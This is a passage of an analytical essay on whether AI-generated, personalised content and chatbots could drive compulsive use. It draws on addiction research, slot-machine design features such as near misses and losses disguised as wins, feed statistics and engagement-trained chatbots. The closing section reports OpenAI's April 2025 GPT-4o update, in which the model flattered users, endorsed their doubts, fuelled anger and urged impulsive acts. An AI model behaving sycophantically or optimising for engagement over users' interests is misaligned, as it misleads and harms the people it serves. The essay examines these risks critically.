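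In a third account, the cause is weakened self-control, linked to changes in the frontal cortex. Robinson and Berridge accept that this contributes and disagree mainly about emphasis. They think the abnormal urge comes first, and poor control makes it harder to resist.

These processes could all produce the same number of hours on an app, but they should differ in other ways. Someone escaping distress would feel worse before opening the app and better afterwards. A habitual user would open it without noticing, especially when distracted. Someone with weak self-control would struggle with many temptations, while a sensitised user would feel especially drawn to this app and its cues.

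### Objections to the theory

The most serious objection is that several brain-scan studies have found fewer dopamine receptors, or less dopamine release, in people addicted to drugs, which seems to be the opposite of sensitisation. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use may itself reduce the number of receptors, and that a laboratory lacks the surroundings that trigger a sensitised response. They cite studies in which cocaine users showed heightened dopamine responses when they prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. The reply is reasonable, but it lets the theory fit both high and low readings. Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026) write in *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* that it is still debated whether repeated drug use produces progressively larger dopamine responses in people.

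The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to "liking", so it is consistent with other critics' observation that many addicted people enjoy their drug as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for this misunderstanding of the theory, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining. They now cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

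Critics also object that drug use is a choice and not a compulsion, because users respond to threats and incentives. Robinson and Berridge answer that an intense urge can distort choice without removing it, much as starvation does. A person may resist such an urge many times and still give in eventually. If someone has a 97% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, their chance of resisting a hundred in a row is about 5%.

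### From drugs to behaviour

Some patients who take drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to pursue ordinary rewards compulsively, such as gambling, shopping or sex. The disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, and doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Fleury and colleagues give rates for these compulsions of 7.2% on levodopa, 14% on agonists and 17.7% on both. Roughly another 3–5% of patients take far more of their medication than prescribed, and Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

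The disease is not a necessary cause, since agonists have had similar effects in people treated for pituitary tumours and, less often, restless legs. Pleasure may still play a part. In the only study that followed patients with strong mood swings over time, compulsive behaviour was more closely associated with euphoria while on medication than with low mood between doses. These cases show that a drug that alters the dopamine system can lead people to gamble or shop compulsively in ordinary casinos and shops, but not that a casino or an app can alter the system in the same way.

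Gambling offers a more direct test because no drug is involved, but the findings conflict. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* (Zack, Featherstone and colleagues, 2014) describes a brain-imaging study in which men with a gambling problem released more dopamine after a dose of amphetamine than other men did. The study could not show whether gambling had caused the difference or the difference had led the men to gamble. *Striatal ups or downs?* (Goudriaan, 2023) compared 24 patients with gambling disorder and 22 other people as they waited to win money. It found no difference between the groups in the striatum, a region central to reward, with or without pictures of gambling. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

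Linnet interprets stronger brain responses before a bet as more "wanting", and weaker responses after a win as less "liking". But the weaker responses are in dopamine-rich areas, and according to Robinson and Berridge, dopamine does not produce "liking". The brain's own opioids, which many researchers link to pleasure, may be a better measure of it. *Blunted Endogenous Opioid Release Following an Oral Amphetamine Challenge in Pathological Gamblers* reports that 14 gamblers released less of these opioids, and felt less euphoria, than 15 healthy volunteers, though this was in response to amphetamine rather than gambling.

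*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to studying digital media. It surveyed 749 people about gaming, social media and television series as well as drugs. Participants imagined doing each activity they felt they had overdone, then rated how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist it. Heavier users reported needing more willpower, but expected about the same pleasure or slightly less. The theory predicts this gap, but needing more willpower could equally reflect weak self-control. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show that anyone's "wanting" had grown.

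### Uncertain rewards and vulnerable people

Experiments on rats suggest that unpredictable rewards can cause sensitisation without any drug. Zack and colleagues describe a study by Singer and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever for a sweet drink in 55 daily sessions. One group earned a drink after every 20 presses, the other after a varying number that averaged 20. When both groups later received a small dose of amphetamine, the second group moved about 50% more than the first.

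Zack and colleagues then removed the lever. A light came on 15 times a session, followed by sugar water either every time or a fixed share of the time. Another group got sugar water regularly without any light. In all three experiments, the rats that had received sugar water after half of the lights later reacted most to amphetamine, though the effects were modest. In the first experiment, the rats that always got sugar water after the light tended to visit the dish more while the light was on. Uncertainty had changed the rats' response to a drug, which is evidence of a change in the dopamine system but not of a growing compulsion to drink sugar water.

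Even with drugs, only some individuals seem to sensitise. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. In animals, susceptibility varies with genes, sex, past stress and the pattern of use. For example, short binges with pauses between them sensitise rats more than continuous access does. Fleury and colleagues report that Parkinson's patients who develop compulsive behaviours tended to be more drawn to novelty and reward beforehand.

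### A strong stimulus or a changed person

A supernormal stimulus is strong the first time someone encounters it. Sensitisation is a change in the person over repeated exposure, and it can happen even if the stimulus stays the same. A study of snacks shows that either can occur without the other.

Temple, Ziegler and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitization of the reinforcing value of high energy density foods*, measured how many mouse clicks 201 adolescents would make to earn food. At first, crisps, biscuits or chocolate got an average score of 151, against 84 for fruit or low-fat yoghurt. The participants then ate a portion of their chosen food every day for two weeks and took the test again. The results, together with those from the rats, illustrate all four combinations:

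- **Strong and sensitising.** For 36 of the adolescents, the score for the snack rose from about 151 to 249.
- **Strong but not sensitising.** For the other 165, the score for the same kinds of snack fell on average from about 150 to 59.
- **Ordinary but sensitising.** Sugar water that followed a light half the time left rats more responsive to amphetamine than the same sugar water did when it always followed.
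- **Ordinary and not sensitising.** The average score for fruit and yoghurt hardly changed.

Before the two weeks began, the 36 had worked no harder for the snack than the others and had liked it about as much. The initial strength of the stimulus therefore did not predict who would come to work harder for it. Some of the difference between the groups must be chance, because Temple and colleagues sorted people by whether their score went up, and scores vary from one test to the next. But the 36 also gained slightly more weight over the following two years, which suggests that the difference was not all chance. It is less clear whether they "wanted" the snack more or had come to like it more, because the sorting used only their clicks.

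### What would support Persistence

Suppose Mara will click 200 times in her first week to unlock ten more minutes of generated clips, and rates her enjoyment at 7 out of 10. If eight weeks later she will click 400 times and rates it 9, she may have come to enjoy the app more. If she will click only 60 times, the novelty has worn off. If she will click 400 times and still rates it 7, or lower, her "wanting" has grown without her "liking", as incentive sensitisation predicts. If she will still click 200 times but her enjoyment has dropped to 4, persistence holds in a weaker form, because her wanting has stayed the same while her liking fell. Minutes of use alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a study has to measure both wanting and liking in the same people over time, as one trial of chatbots has done.

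A month without the app would make the test more informative, because sensitisation should survive the break and a notification or the sight of the app's icon should quickly bring the urge back. Comparing Mara's group with people who use an ordinary feed for the same period would show whether generated content has any additional effect. The results need to cover individuals as well as averages, because in the snack study the average score across all 201 adolescents fell even though it rose by more than half for a minority.

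## What gambling machines do without an exaggerated stimulus

Some people play slot machines to the point of physical and financial exhaustion, according to Princeton University Press, the publisher of Natasha Dow Schull's *Addiction by Design* (2012), a study of machine gambling. The cherries on the machines are not a supernormal stimulus. Much of the machines' hold on players seems to come from the timing of the game and the way it responds to each bet. Timing and feedback might also keep people watching mediocre videos or reading mediocre chatbot replies.

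### What happens in one spin

A slot machine fixes the result before its reels start to spin. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) explains that a random number generator runs constantly inside the machine, stepping through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. Pressing the button selects the generator's current value, which corresponds to a set of reel positions. Pressing it a thousandth of a second later would have selected a different value, so practice does not help.

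*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 51 studies, describes slot machines with virtual or "weighted" reels, which make the positions next to a jackpot symbol more likely to come up. On a reel with 20 equally likely positions, one of them a jackpot symbol, the symbol would stop on the payline, the line that determines wins, 5% of the time and just above or below it 10% of the time. If the program instead gives the jackpot position a 1% chance and each of its two neighbours a 10% chance, the symbol stops just above or below the payline twenty times as often as on it, rather than twice as often.

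Schull (2013) reports that a player on a gambling machine can complete a game every three to four seconds, or 900 to 1,200 games an hour. Schull also cites the psychiatrist Robert Breen, who found that regular players of video slots became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for people who bet on cards or sports. Speed may explain part of this gap, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. Barton and colleagues note that the machines seem to attract more people with depression than other forms of gambling do.

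### Rewards at random

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that sets when and how often a behaviour earns a reward. Slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. If that chance is 20%, a win comes once in five presses on average, but there is still an 11% chance of no win in ten presses, so a player can infer little from ten losses in a row. If the machine paid on exactly every fifth press, a player would notice by the sixth losing press that something had changed. This difference may partly explain the partial-reinforcement effect, the finding that people and animals persist longer after rewards stop if the rewards had been occasional.

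Pisklak and colleagues built a plain gambling game for students, with three circles on a black screen. Each click cost 5 cents, and three red circles paid 40 cents. Wins came on about one click in five, so the average click earned a net 3 cents. After 300 clicks the wins stopped without warning. Of the 296 students, 178 got this far, and many of them clicked more than 100 times after that. Those clicks cost them over $5, and the most anyone could have taken home was $9.50.

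Coloured circles are far from an exaggerated stimulus, so the result supports the claim that a reward schedule can sustain behaviour without one. It does not show how much the unpredictability contributed, because no group won on every click for comparison. The game also did not hold everyone, since the other 118 students left while clicking was still profitable on average.

### Playing in order to keep playing

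Schull spent nearly two decades studying the American gambling industry and interviewed hundreds of gambling addicts and game designers. Schull was surprised that most of the addicts did not expect to win big. They wanted what some of them call "the zone", a trance-like absorption in which their worries fade and they lose their sense of time and of what money is worth. A clinician in Las Vegas said that patients talk about "climbing into the screen and getting lost". Schull told MIT News about a gambler who felt irritated when she won, because she had to wait while the machine added up the jackpot.

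The industry calls this kind of play "time on device", and it is especially profitable. Over the decade before Schull's article, designers concentrated on games that take money slowly and pay out a steady flow of small wins. One designer said the best customers "want to be totally absorbed, get into a rhythm" rather than be entertained.

These players resemble people who use a drug for relief at least as much as they resemble people with sensitised "wanting". Their accounts of compulsive play are vivid, but they come from people who already had a problem, so they cannot show how common the zone is or which feature of the machine produces it. The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, says that addiction lies in people, not machines. People and machines may both contribute. Schull cites government-commissioned studies in which problem gamblers supplied 30 to 60% of slot machine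 revenue. When so much revenue comes from problem gamblers, a company that tries to increase time on device will tend to favour designs that suit compulsive players, whatever its intentions. Pressure describes this mechanism.

### Near misses

On a slot machine, two cherries and a lemon look almost like a win, but the player loses as much as on any other losing spin. In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that these near misses encourage people to keep playing and cost the machine's owner nothing.

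Barton and colleagues found good evidence that people react to near misses. By their count, near misses raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 10 of 11 studies, and nine studies found more motivation to play or more persistence, though many players disliked near misses. The effects on betting were inconsistent. Three studies found longer sessions, but three others found no change in how many times people gambled. After a near miss, the next bet went up in one study, went down in another, and stayed the same in a third.

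The best-known result is that near misses keep people playing longest when they occur on about 30% of spins. In 2001 Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed both wins and near misses and counted how many more spins people played. The averages were 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, still present 30% as the rate that drives persistence. They explain that near misses do not predict wins consistently at 15%, and that too few of them are paired with a win at 45%.

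Pisklak and colleagues doubt this result. The 30% group's advantage was only about four spins, and its members varied so much that a few very persistent people could have produced that difference. No near misses appeared while the researchers were counting spins, so near misses could not have been rewarding play at that point. When Ghezzi and colleagues ran three similar experiments, the rate of near misses mattered in only one, where the most effective rate was 66%.

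Another much-cited study, by Côté and colleagues, found that people played longer if near misses continued after the wins had stopped. But in the first part of that experiment, 9 of the 12 near misses came immediately before a win, so participants could have learned that a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning next time. On a real machine, a near miss doesn't predict a win. Other weak results are also cited as evidence. *Associations Between Taq1A/C957T Polymorphic Variants and Autonomic Responsivity* (Hultman, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by MacLin and colleagues to show that near misses prolong sessions, but according to Pisklak and colleagues, the differences in that study were not statistically significant.

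Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. Eight pigeons pecked for food, which they received when three circles turned red. The researchers stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near misses, in which the first two circles were red, or "far misses", in which the last two were. The birds pecked an average of 613 times with near misses and 784 times with far misses. In a second version, which marked the losing positions in blue, they averaged 678 pecks with near misses and 573 with far misses. The two differences were in opposite directions, and neither was significant. The 178 students took the same test after their own wins stopped and also showed no significant difference.

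The student data are only weak evidence that near misses have no effect. They were about 2.4 times as likely if near misses did nothing as if they had an effect. The method may also be insensitive to such effects. In a further experiment, pigeons pecked eagerly at a signal that reliably came before food, but once the food stopped, seeing the signal on 80% of trials instead of 20% did not make them persist longer. This casts doubt on the earlier positive studies that used the method, as well as the negative ones.

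A more realistic simulation gave different results. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) found that near misses increased people's motivation to continue and made them start the next spin sooner and bet more on it. Each study had between 148 and 172 participants, and one spin in three was a near miss, according to the journal version (Palmer, 2023). King-Parker and Sharman suggest that stationary symbols, like the circles Pisklak and colleagues used, may lack something that spinning reels provide.

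Even so, people can want to continue and bet more without playing for longer. FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* records a scratch-card experiment by Stange and Dixon in which near misses raised the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought. Near misses probably intensify the moment after a loss. Whether they also lengthen sessions is unresolved, and anyone who applies the idea to AI products should not treat it as established.

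### Losses disguised as wins

Many modern machines let a player bet on several lines at once. Barton and colleagues give the example of someone who bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in all, and gets 30 back. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the same kind of sounds and animations as for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

King-Parker and Sharman describe a simulation by Harrigan and colleagues of a slot game called Moneystorm, with 5,000 spins on one line and 5,000 on twenty:

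| | One line | Twenty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each spin, in credits | 1 | 20 |
| Spins that paid something | 15.4% | 47.9% |
| Total bet | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Total paid back | 4,525 | 90,504 |
| Total lost | 475 | 9,496 |

The machine keeps about 9.5% of the money bet whether the player bets on one line or twenty. With twenty lines, it pays something on nearly every second spin instead of every sixth or seventh, but the player loses twenty times as much per spin on average.

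The evidence that losses disguised as wins mislead players is better than the evidence on near misses. Five studies in the review by Barton and colleagues found that players overestimated how often they had won. *“Losses disguised as wins” in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation* (Myles, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found the same in a large online sample. The sound seems to matter. *Am I Winning or Losing?* reports that people usually start the next round sooner after a loss than after a win. The length of the pause between rounds therefore indicates how a player has taken the result. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sound after disguised losses with a negative one. Players' pauses then became more like those after ordinary losses, and their estimates of how often they had won fell.

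*Behavioral Responses to Losses Disguised as Wins* (Jones, Nichols and Sundali) analysed 17 million plays by 42,669 real gamblers. After three disguised losses in a row that each returned more than 75% of the bet, players tended to raise their next bet. The study was observational, so players who had such streaks may have gambled differently from others anyway. Larger bets also don't prove that players gambled for longer.

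### How much these features explain

The look of a game seems to matter less than its feedback. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) let 990 online gamblers risk a £5 bonus on a simulated slot game. Some could switch between four themes with different pictures and sounds, while the others had only one. The sequence of wins and losses was the same for both groups, and the choice of themes made no clear difference to how long people played. However, participants played a median of only 12 spins, and the study excluded people with severe gambling problems. It also tested only variety, so one especially attractive theme might still have an effect.

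Newall and colleagues cite a finding that, among more than 40,000 customers of an online casino, eight features of the games together explained only 7.7% of the differences in how many bets people made. This figure may understate the effect of design. If every game in the data is fast, speed cannot explain why one customer bets more than another, even if it makes them all bet more.

Changing the machines would be a better test. Britain's Gambling Commission now requires online slot games to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin and to stop presenting losses as wins. That speed limit still allows 1,440 spins an hour, more than the machines Schull described. But comparing the same customers before and after such a rule would separate the effect of the design from the effect of who chooses to play, especially with customers in a country without the rule as a comparison group.

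### The regenerate button

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Many chatbots and image generators have a button that asks for another attempt. Someone who wants a picture of a dragon presses it, gets a dragon with five legs a few seconds later, and presses again. If one picture in five is good enough, the rewards follow the same schedule as in the students' game.

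*The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), by M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, identifies four features that might encourage addictive use: answers that vary unpredictably, text that appears immediately and word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. Shen and Yoon compare the unpredictable answers to playing a slot machine, and the way the text appears to the machine's graphics. However, they infer the effect on dopamine from neuroscience and did not measure it in chatbot users, as *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026) points out.

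Users themselves mostly mention other features. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. Among the roughly 93 entries that mentioned a design feature and fitted one of the paper's three types, 32 mentioned customisation and 27 the limitless nature of chatbots. Only four mentioned instant feedback. The paper had no category for unpredictable answers, though one user blamed the variety of new responses. This is only weak evidence against the slot machine comparison, because people may not notice the reward schedule that affects them. In two studies that Barton and colleagues reviewed, players could not tell apart machines with different rates of near misses.

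The comparison also fails when users can improve their results, so whether it applies to a product depends on how someone uses it. Pisklak and colleagues contrast slot machines with basketball, where a shot that nearly goes in helps the player adjust the next one. An image of a dragon with five legs can help in the same way if the user rewrites the request to ask for four. If the user presses the button again without changing anything, the next attempt is another independent draw, and the near miss offers no more guidance than one on a slot machine.

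### No money to win back

The largest difference between slot machines and generative AI is that slot machine players risk money on every spin. Many chase their losses, betting more in the hope of winning the money back. A bad chatbot reply usually wastes a few seconds, so users have much less reason to chase. The difference shrinks when a service charges for each image or video, because users then pay for every failed attempt. Disguised losses have only a rough equivalent, such as a cheerful chatbot message that a program is fixed when it still crashes.

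But money also limits play, because gamblers eventually run out of it. Someone with a free chatbot or a flat subscription may never reach such a limit. Shen and colleagues argue that limitless topics and parallel chats remove the natural cues to stop. Designers can restore some of these cues. For example, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes six ways to add friction to each exchange. These were meant to make use more thoughtful, not to reduce it, but researchers could use similar designs to test whether a slower chatbot leads to shorter sessions.

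A test of content alone would miss this route to compulsive use. Viewers in a laboratory who watched every clip from Mara's app separately might find none more gripping than an ordinary video, yet the unpredictable mix of funny and dull clips could still keep her watching. To detect this, an experimenter would have to show different groups the same clips and change only the timing, for example by adding a pause after each clip or putting the funny ones at predictable intervals.

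## What per-user generation adds to a ranked feed

A ranked feed, like a generator, can play the next clip automatically and mix funny clips with dull ones at unpredictable intervals. If generation makes an app harder to leave, the difference has to come from the clips themselves. The second premise, reach, is that clips made for one person can outdo those a feed selects. Feeds and generators both search for whatever that person responds to most, and simple statistics give a rough estimate of how strong a response each can find.

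### The best of a million

Suppose each video in a catalogue has a score for its appeal to Mara, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that also describes people's heights. Most videos are close to the average and very few are far above it. The lead of the best video over the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread), grows slowly with the size of the catalogue:

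| Videos in the catalogue | Lead of the best video |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

The first thousandfold increase in the catalogue's size extends the lead by about half, and the second by about a quarter. A flood of AI-made videos would therefore do little for Mara if they resembled the existing ones. Such a flood may already exist. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the video-editing company Kapwing classed 294 of the first 500 videos on a new TikTok account as AI-made junk. This is weak evidence because it comes from one account, and Kapwing's definition also covers poor compilations with AI-written scripts. The count also isn't evidence about per-user generation, because TikTok had almost no information about the new account's owner.

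The figures in the table depend on the assumption that the videos' appeal to Mara follows a bell curve. If a few videos appealed to her vastly more than the rest, as a few people own vastly more than others, a larger catalogue would help more. Under one such distribution, a thousand times as many videos would make the best one ten times as appealing.

A feed also has to find the best video, and it must rely on predictions of appeal to do so. If predicted and actual appeal have a correlation of 0.5, the video with the highest prediction is on average half as far above the mean as the table shows. Choosing from a million videos then gives a lead of 2.4, which is less than the lead from a perfect choice among a thousand. Raising the correlation to 0.7 would increase the lead to 3.4, while enlarging the catalogue to a billion would increase it to 3.0. A company with a large catalogue may therefore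 gain more from improving its predictions than from adding videos.

### Climbing beyond the catalogue

A generator can start from a clip that Mara liked, make several variations, keep the one she responds to best and vary that one again, so it does not depend on a good video turning up by chance.

Suppose a clip's appeal is the sum of 100 independent, equally important features, such as its pace, the narrator's voice and the type of joke. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10, because independent variations partly cancel out. The best of a million clips would have a total about 49 above average, so its features would be on average only half a standard deviation better than usual. A clip in which every feature was one standard deviation better would have a total 100 above average, or 10 standard deviations. About one clip in six is that good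 on any single feature, but a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 10²³ clips, far more than any catalogue could hold.

This is a good reason to take Reach seriously, but the sum holds only if each feature keeps adding to the response. In the experiments on gull chicks, a model with three of the red rod's features drew as many pecks as the rod. Features can also interfere with each other, as when fast cutting ruins a joke that needs a pause. And if Mara's response to a feature peaks near what she already knows, moving that feature one standard deviation may be too far.

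Regardless of this arithmetic, generation can also make clips that include Mara's own face, her dog or a joke about her flatmate. No feed could find such clips in a public catalogue, because nobody else had a reason to make them.

### Learning from one person

To climb, the generator needs to know which variations worked, and a phone mostly provides indirect evidence such as watch time. Mara may stop watching because the clip is dull or because her bus has arrived. Suppose faster cutting increases her watch time by a tenth of its usual variation from clip to clip. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, needs about 1,570 clips of each kind:

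n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

At 200 clips a day, that takes 16 days. Testing 100 features one after another would take more than four years.

A sensible system would vary many features at once and separate their effects statistically, which could cut the time to weeks. It also wouldn't need certainty, since guesses that are right more often than wrong still improve the clips on average. Interactions between features make the task harder, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Mara's tastes also change in the meantime, partly because she tires of what the system shows her. Brain responses, which some experiments have used to steer image generators, might be more informative than watch time, but a phone cannot record them.

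The problem almost disappears when a company combines many people's responses. A million users who each watch 200 clips a day supply the 3,140 responses in under two seconds. A company can quickly learn what most people like, or what people with a history like Mara's tend to like, but it learns slowly what appeals to Mara alone. Feeds already use what companies learn from groups. A generator can use it too, but its special advantage is greatest in fitting content to one person, where the data are scarcest.

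### How strong a feed already is

Defenders of the feed can reply that ranking billions of human-made items is already a powerful search, and that creators keep improving the catalogue. Millions of people watch which videos do well, copy them with changes and post the results, and the ranking system tests those variations on the audience. This process is slower than Mara's app would be, but it tries far more ideas at once.

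Ranking is also still improving. By July 2026, Meta was using a language model to analyse every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for features such as topic and tone. The company told investors that time spent had grown in a year by at least 10% on Instagram, largely because of better recommendations, and by 9% on Facebook video. Meta has an interest in reporting good news, but these figures suggest that earlier feeds had been missing videos that users would have watched for longer. On an earlier call, Meta described its recommendation systems at the time as "primitive compared to what will be possible soon". A generator will have to compete with future feeds, which will probably be harder to beat than today's.

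A feed could run short of excellent videos for one person. If Mara watches 100 clips a day for 100 days, she sees 10,000. Even if the feed ranked a fixed stock of one million clips perfectly for her, the last of these would be only 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.9 for the first. New uploads reduce this problem, and Meta reports that more than half of the recommended content in Instagram's Feed is less than a day old. A generator has no fixed stock to exhaust, though its ideas may stop feeling new to her.

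Neither side of this argument can show how large the difference is. The live test at Kuaishou suggests a small advantage for generation, at least for advertisements in 2026. The advantage could be larger for clips built around private details, or in conversation, where a ready-made reply rarely fits.

### What the products do

Most AI video products have generated videos when someone asked for them and then distributed the results. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of AI-made videos inside the Meta AI app, and Meta has since tested a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, Social Media Today reported. People can make a video from scratch or remix one they find, and the feed becomes more personalised over time. According to a Meta help page, a user chooses an image, optionally describes the animation, waits for a notification that the video is ready and then posts it. The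 personalisation Meta describes therefore selects among videos that users have requested. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes a feed that included a breakdancing mouse, a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish.

OpenAI's Sora app also relied on user requests. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) describes users creating videos and remixing each other's, sometimes inserting themselves as characters. The app reached a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 on the US iPhone charts. In March OpenAI announced it would close the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for the API.

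Computing costs played a large part in this decision. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) also cited growing demand for computing. A company can store an uploaded video once and show it to millions of people, but a clip made for Mara alone has only one viewer to justify its cost. Sora's fall in the charts also shows that AI-made video does not automatically keep its appeal, although chart positions depend heavily on new downloads and are a poor measure of how long existing users stayed.

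Meta has come closer to unrequested generation with still images. Meta (2024) said in September that it was testing AI-generated content in Facebook and Instagram feeds, with some images based on the user's interests. The Decoder's *Meta tests personalized AI content in Facebook and Instagram feeds* likewise says that the images adapted to each user's preferences. A user could tap a suggested prompt to take an image in a new direction, or swipe to get new content in real time. Axios' *Meta's new AI-made posts open a Pandora's box* (2024) pointed out that people had mostly used generative AI to make things they asked for, whereas Meta would now show them generated posts they hadn't requested.

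Some of these images showed the users themselves. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes a man who had used Meta's AI to edit a selfie and later found a slideshow in his feed that showed him in an endless maze of mirrors. PetaPixel's *Instagram Has Started Showing AI-Generated Pictures of Users* (2025) reports that the feature alarmed people, so even a highly personalized image can put off the person it shows.

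This test had most parts of per-user generation, but Meta did not say whether the time someone spent on one image affected the next. Without that feedback, the system adapts to a profile of the user's interests rather than to their response to the last image.

For video, Meta has mainly described plans. Fortune (2026) quotes Zuckerberg predicting in January that the company's apps would soon be able to "even generate great personalized content for you". On its first-quarter call, Meta again said that it would "be able to create personalized content specifically for people", and on the July call it spoke of the "nearly infinite universe" as still to come. None of these statements describes an existing video feed that makes each clip from one viewer's reactions to earlier clips.

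In advertising, the loop from audience response to new content is already partly closed. Meta has introduced a tool that turns data on how one advertisement performed into decisions about the next. But the loop uses the response of a campaign's whole audience, and the advertiser remains involved.

Chatbots are the exception, because they already generate content for individual users at scale. They base each reply on what the user has just said, and text is much cheaper to generate than video. Since chatbot content is already personal, the main open question is what the company trains the model to achieve. That question bears on Pressure, the premise that training on user response pushes systems towards strong stimuli.

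### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained its chatbots for engagement. A language model, small by current standards, wrote four possible replies to each message. A second model, trained on records of earlier chats, scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring reply. The system was in effect a ranked feed that chose from four items, all newly generated for each message.

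The researchers tried scoring models that predicted different things. They assigned new users at random to one of these or to a chatbot without a scoring model, and followed them for 30 days:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
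| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, which measured only conversation length, gains reached 70%. These are large effects for a system that chose among four replies and left the language model unchanged. They are good evidence that training on user response can raise engagement.

The table also shows that longer conversations and higher retention don't always go together. Scoring replies by whether the user kept talking produced the longest conversations, but scoring them by whether the user accepted the reply led about twice as many additional people to return a month later. This is weak evidence that the unpredictable results of regenerating replies are not what draws people back. If they were, choosing replies that made users regenerate less should have brought fewer people back, but those replies may simply have been better.

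The company learned less from users' ratings than from their behaviour. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a scoring model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones, which does not fit well with the idea that exaggerated stimuli made conversations longer.

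Irvine and colleagues also found that writing eight candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and writing sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. Each doubling added about 7% and doubled the cost of running the chatbot. A bell curve predicts a similar pattern, since the best of 4, 8 and 16 random draws averages 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%, so a delay of a little over two seconds would cancel the gain from writing eight replies instead of four.

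Using ten times as many examples also increased the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, roughly twice the increase from making the scoring model ten times larger. The same scoring model served every user, so this benefit came from pooling data across users rather than from learning about each one separately.

The tests did not measure whether users wanted to stop and couldn't, lost sleep, or regretted the time they spent. The researchers assumed that people talk for longer because they find the replies captivating, which is probably true of many users. But the same increase in conversation length could come from many people enjoying a slightly better chat or from a few people talking all night.

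### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem, though it had not set out to prolong conversations. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

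Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the favourable results. It chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

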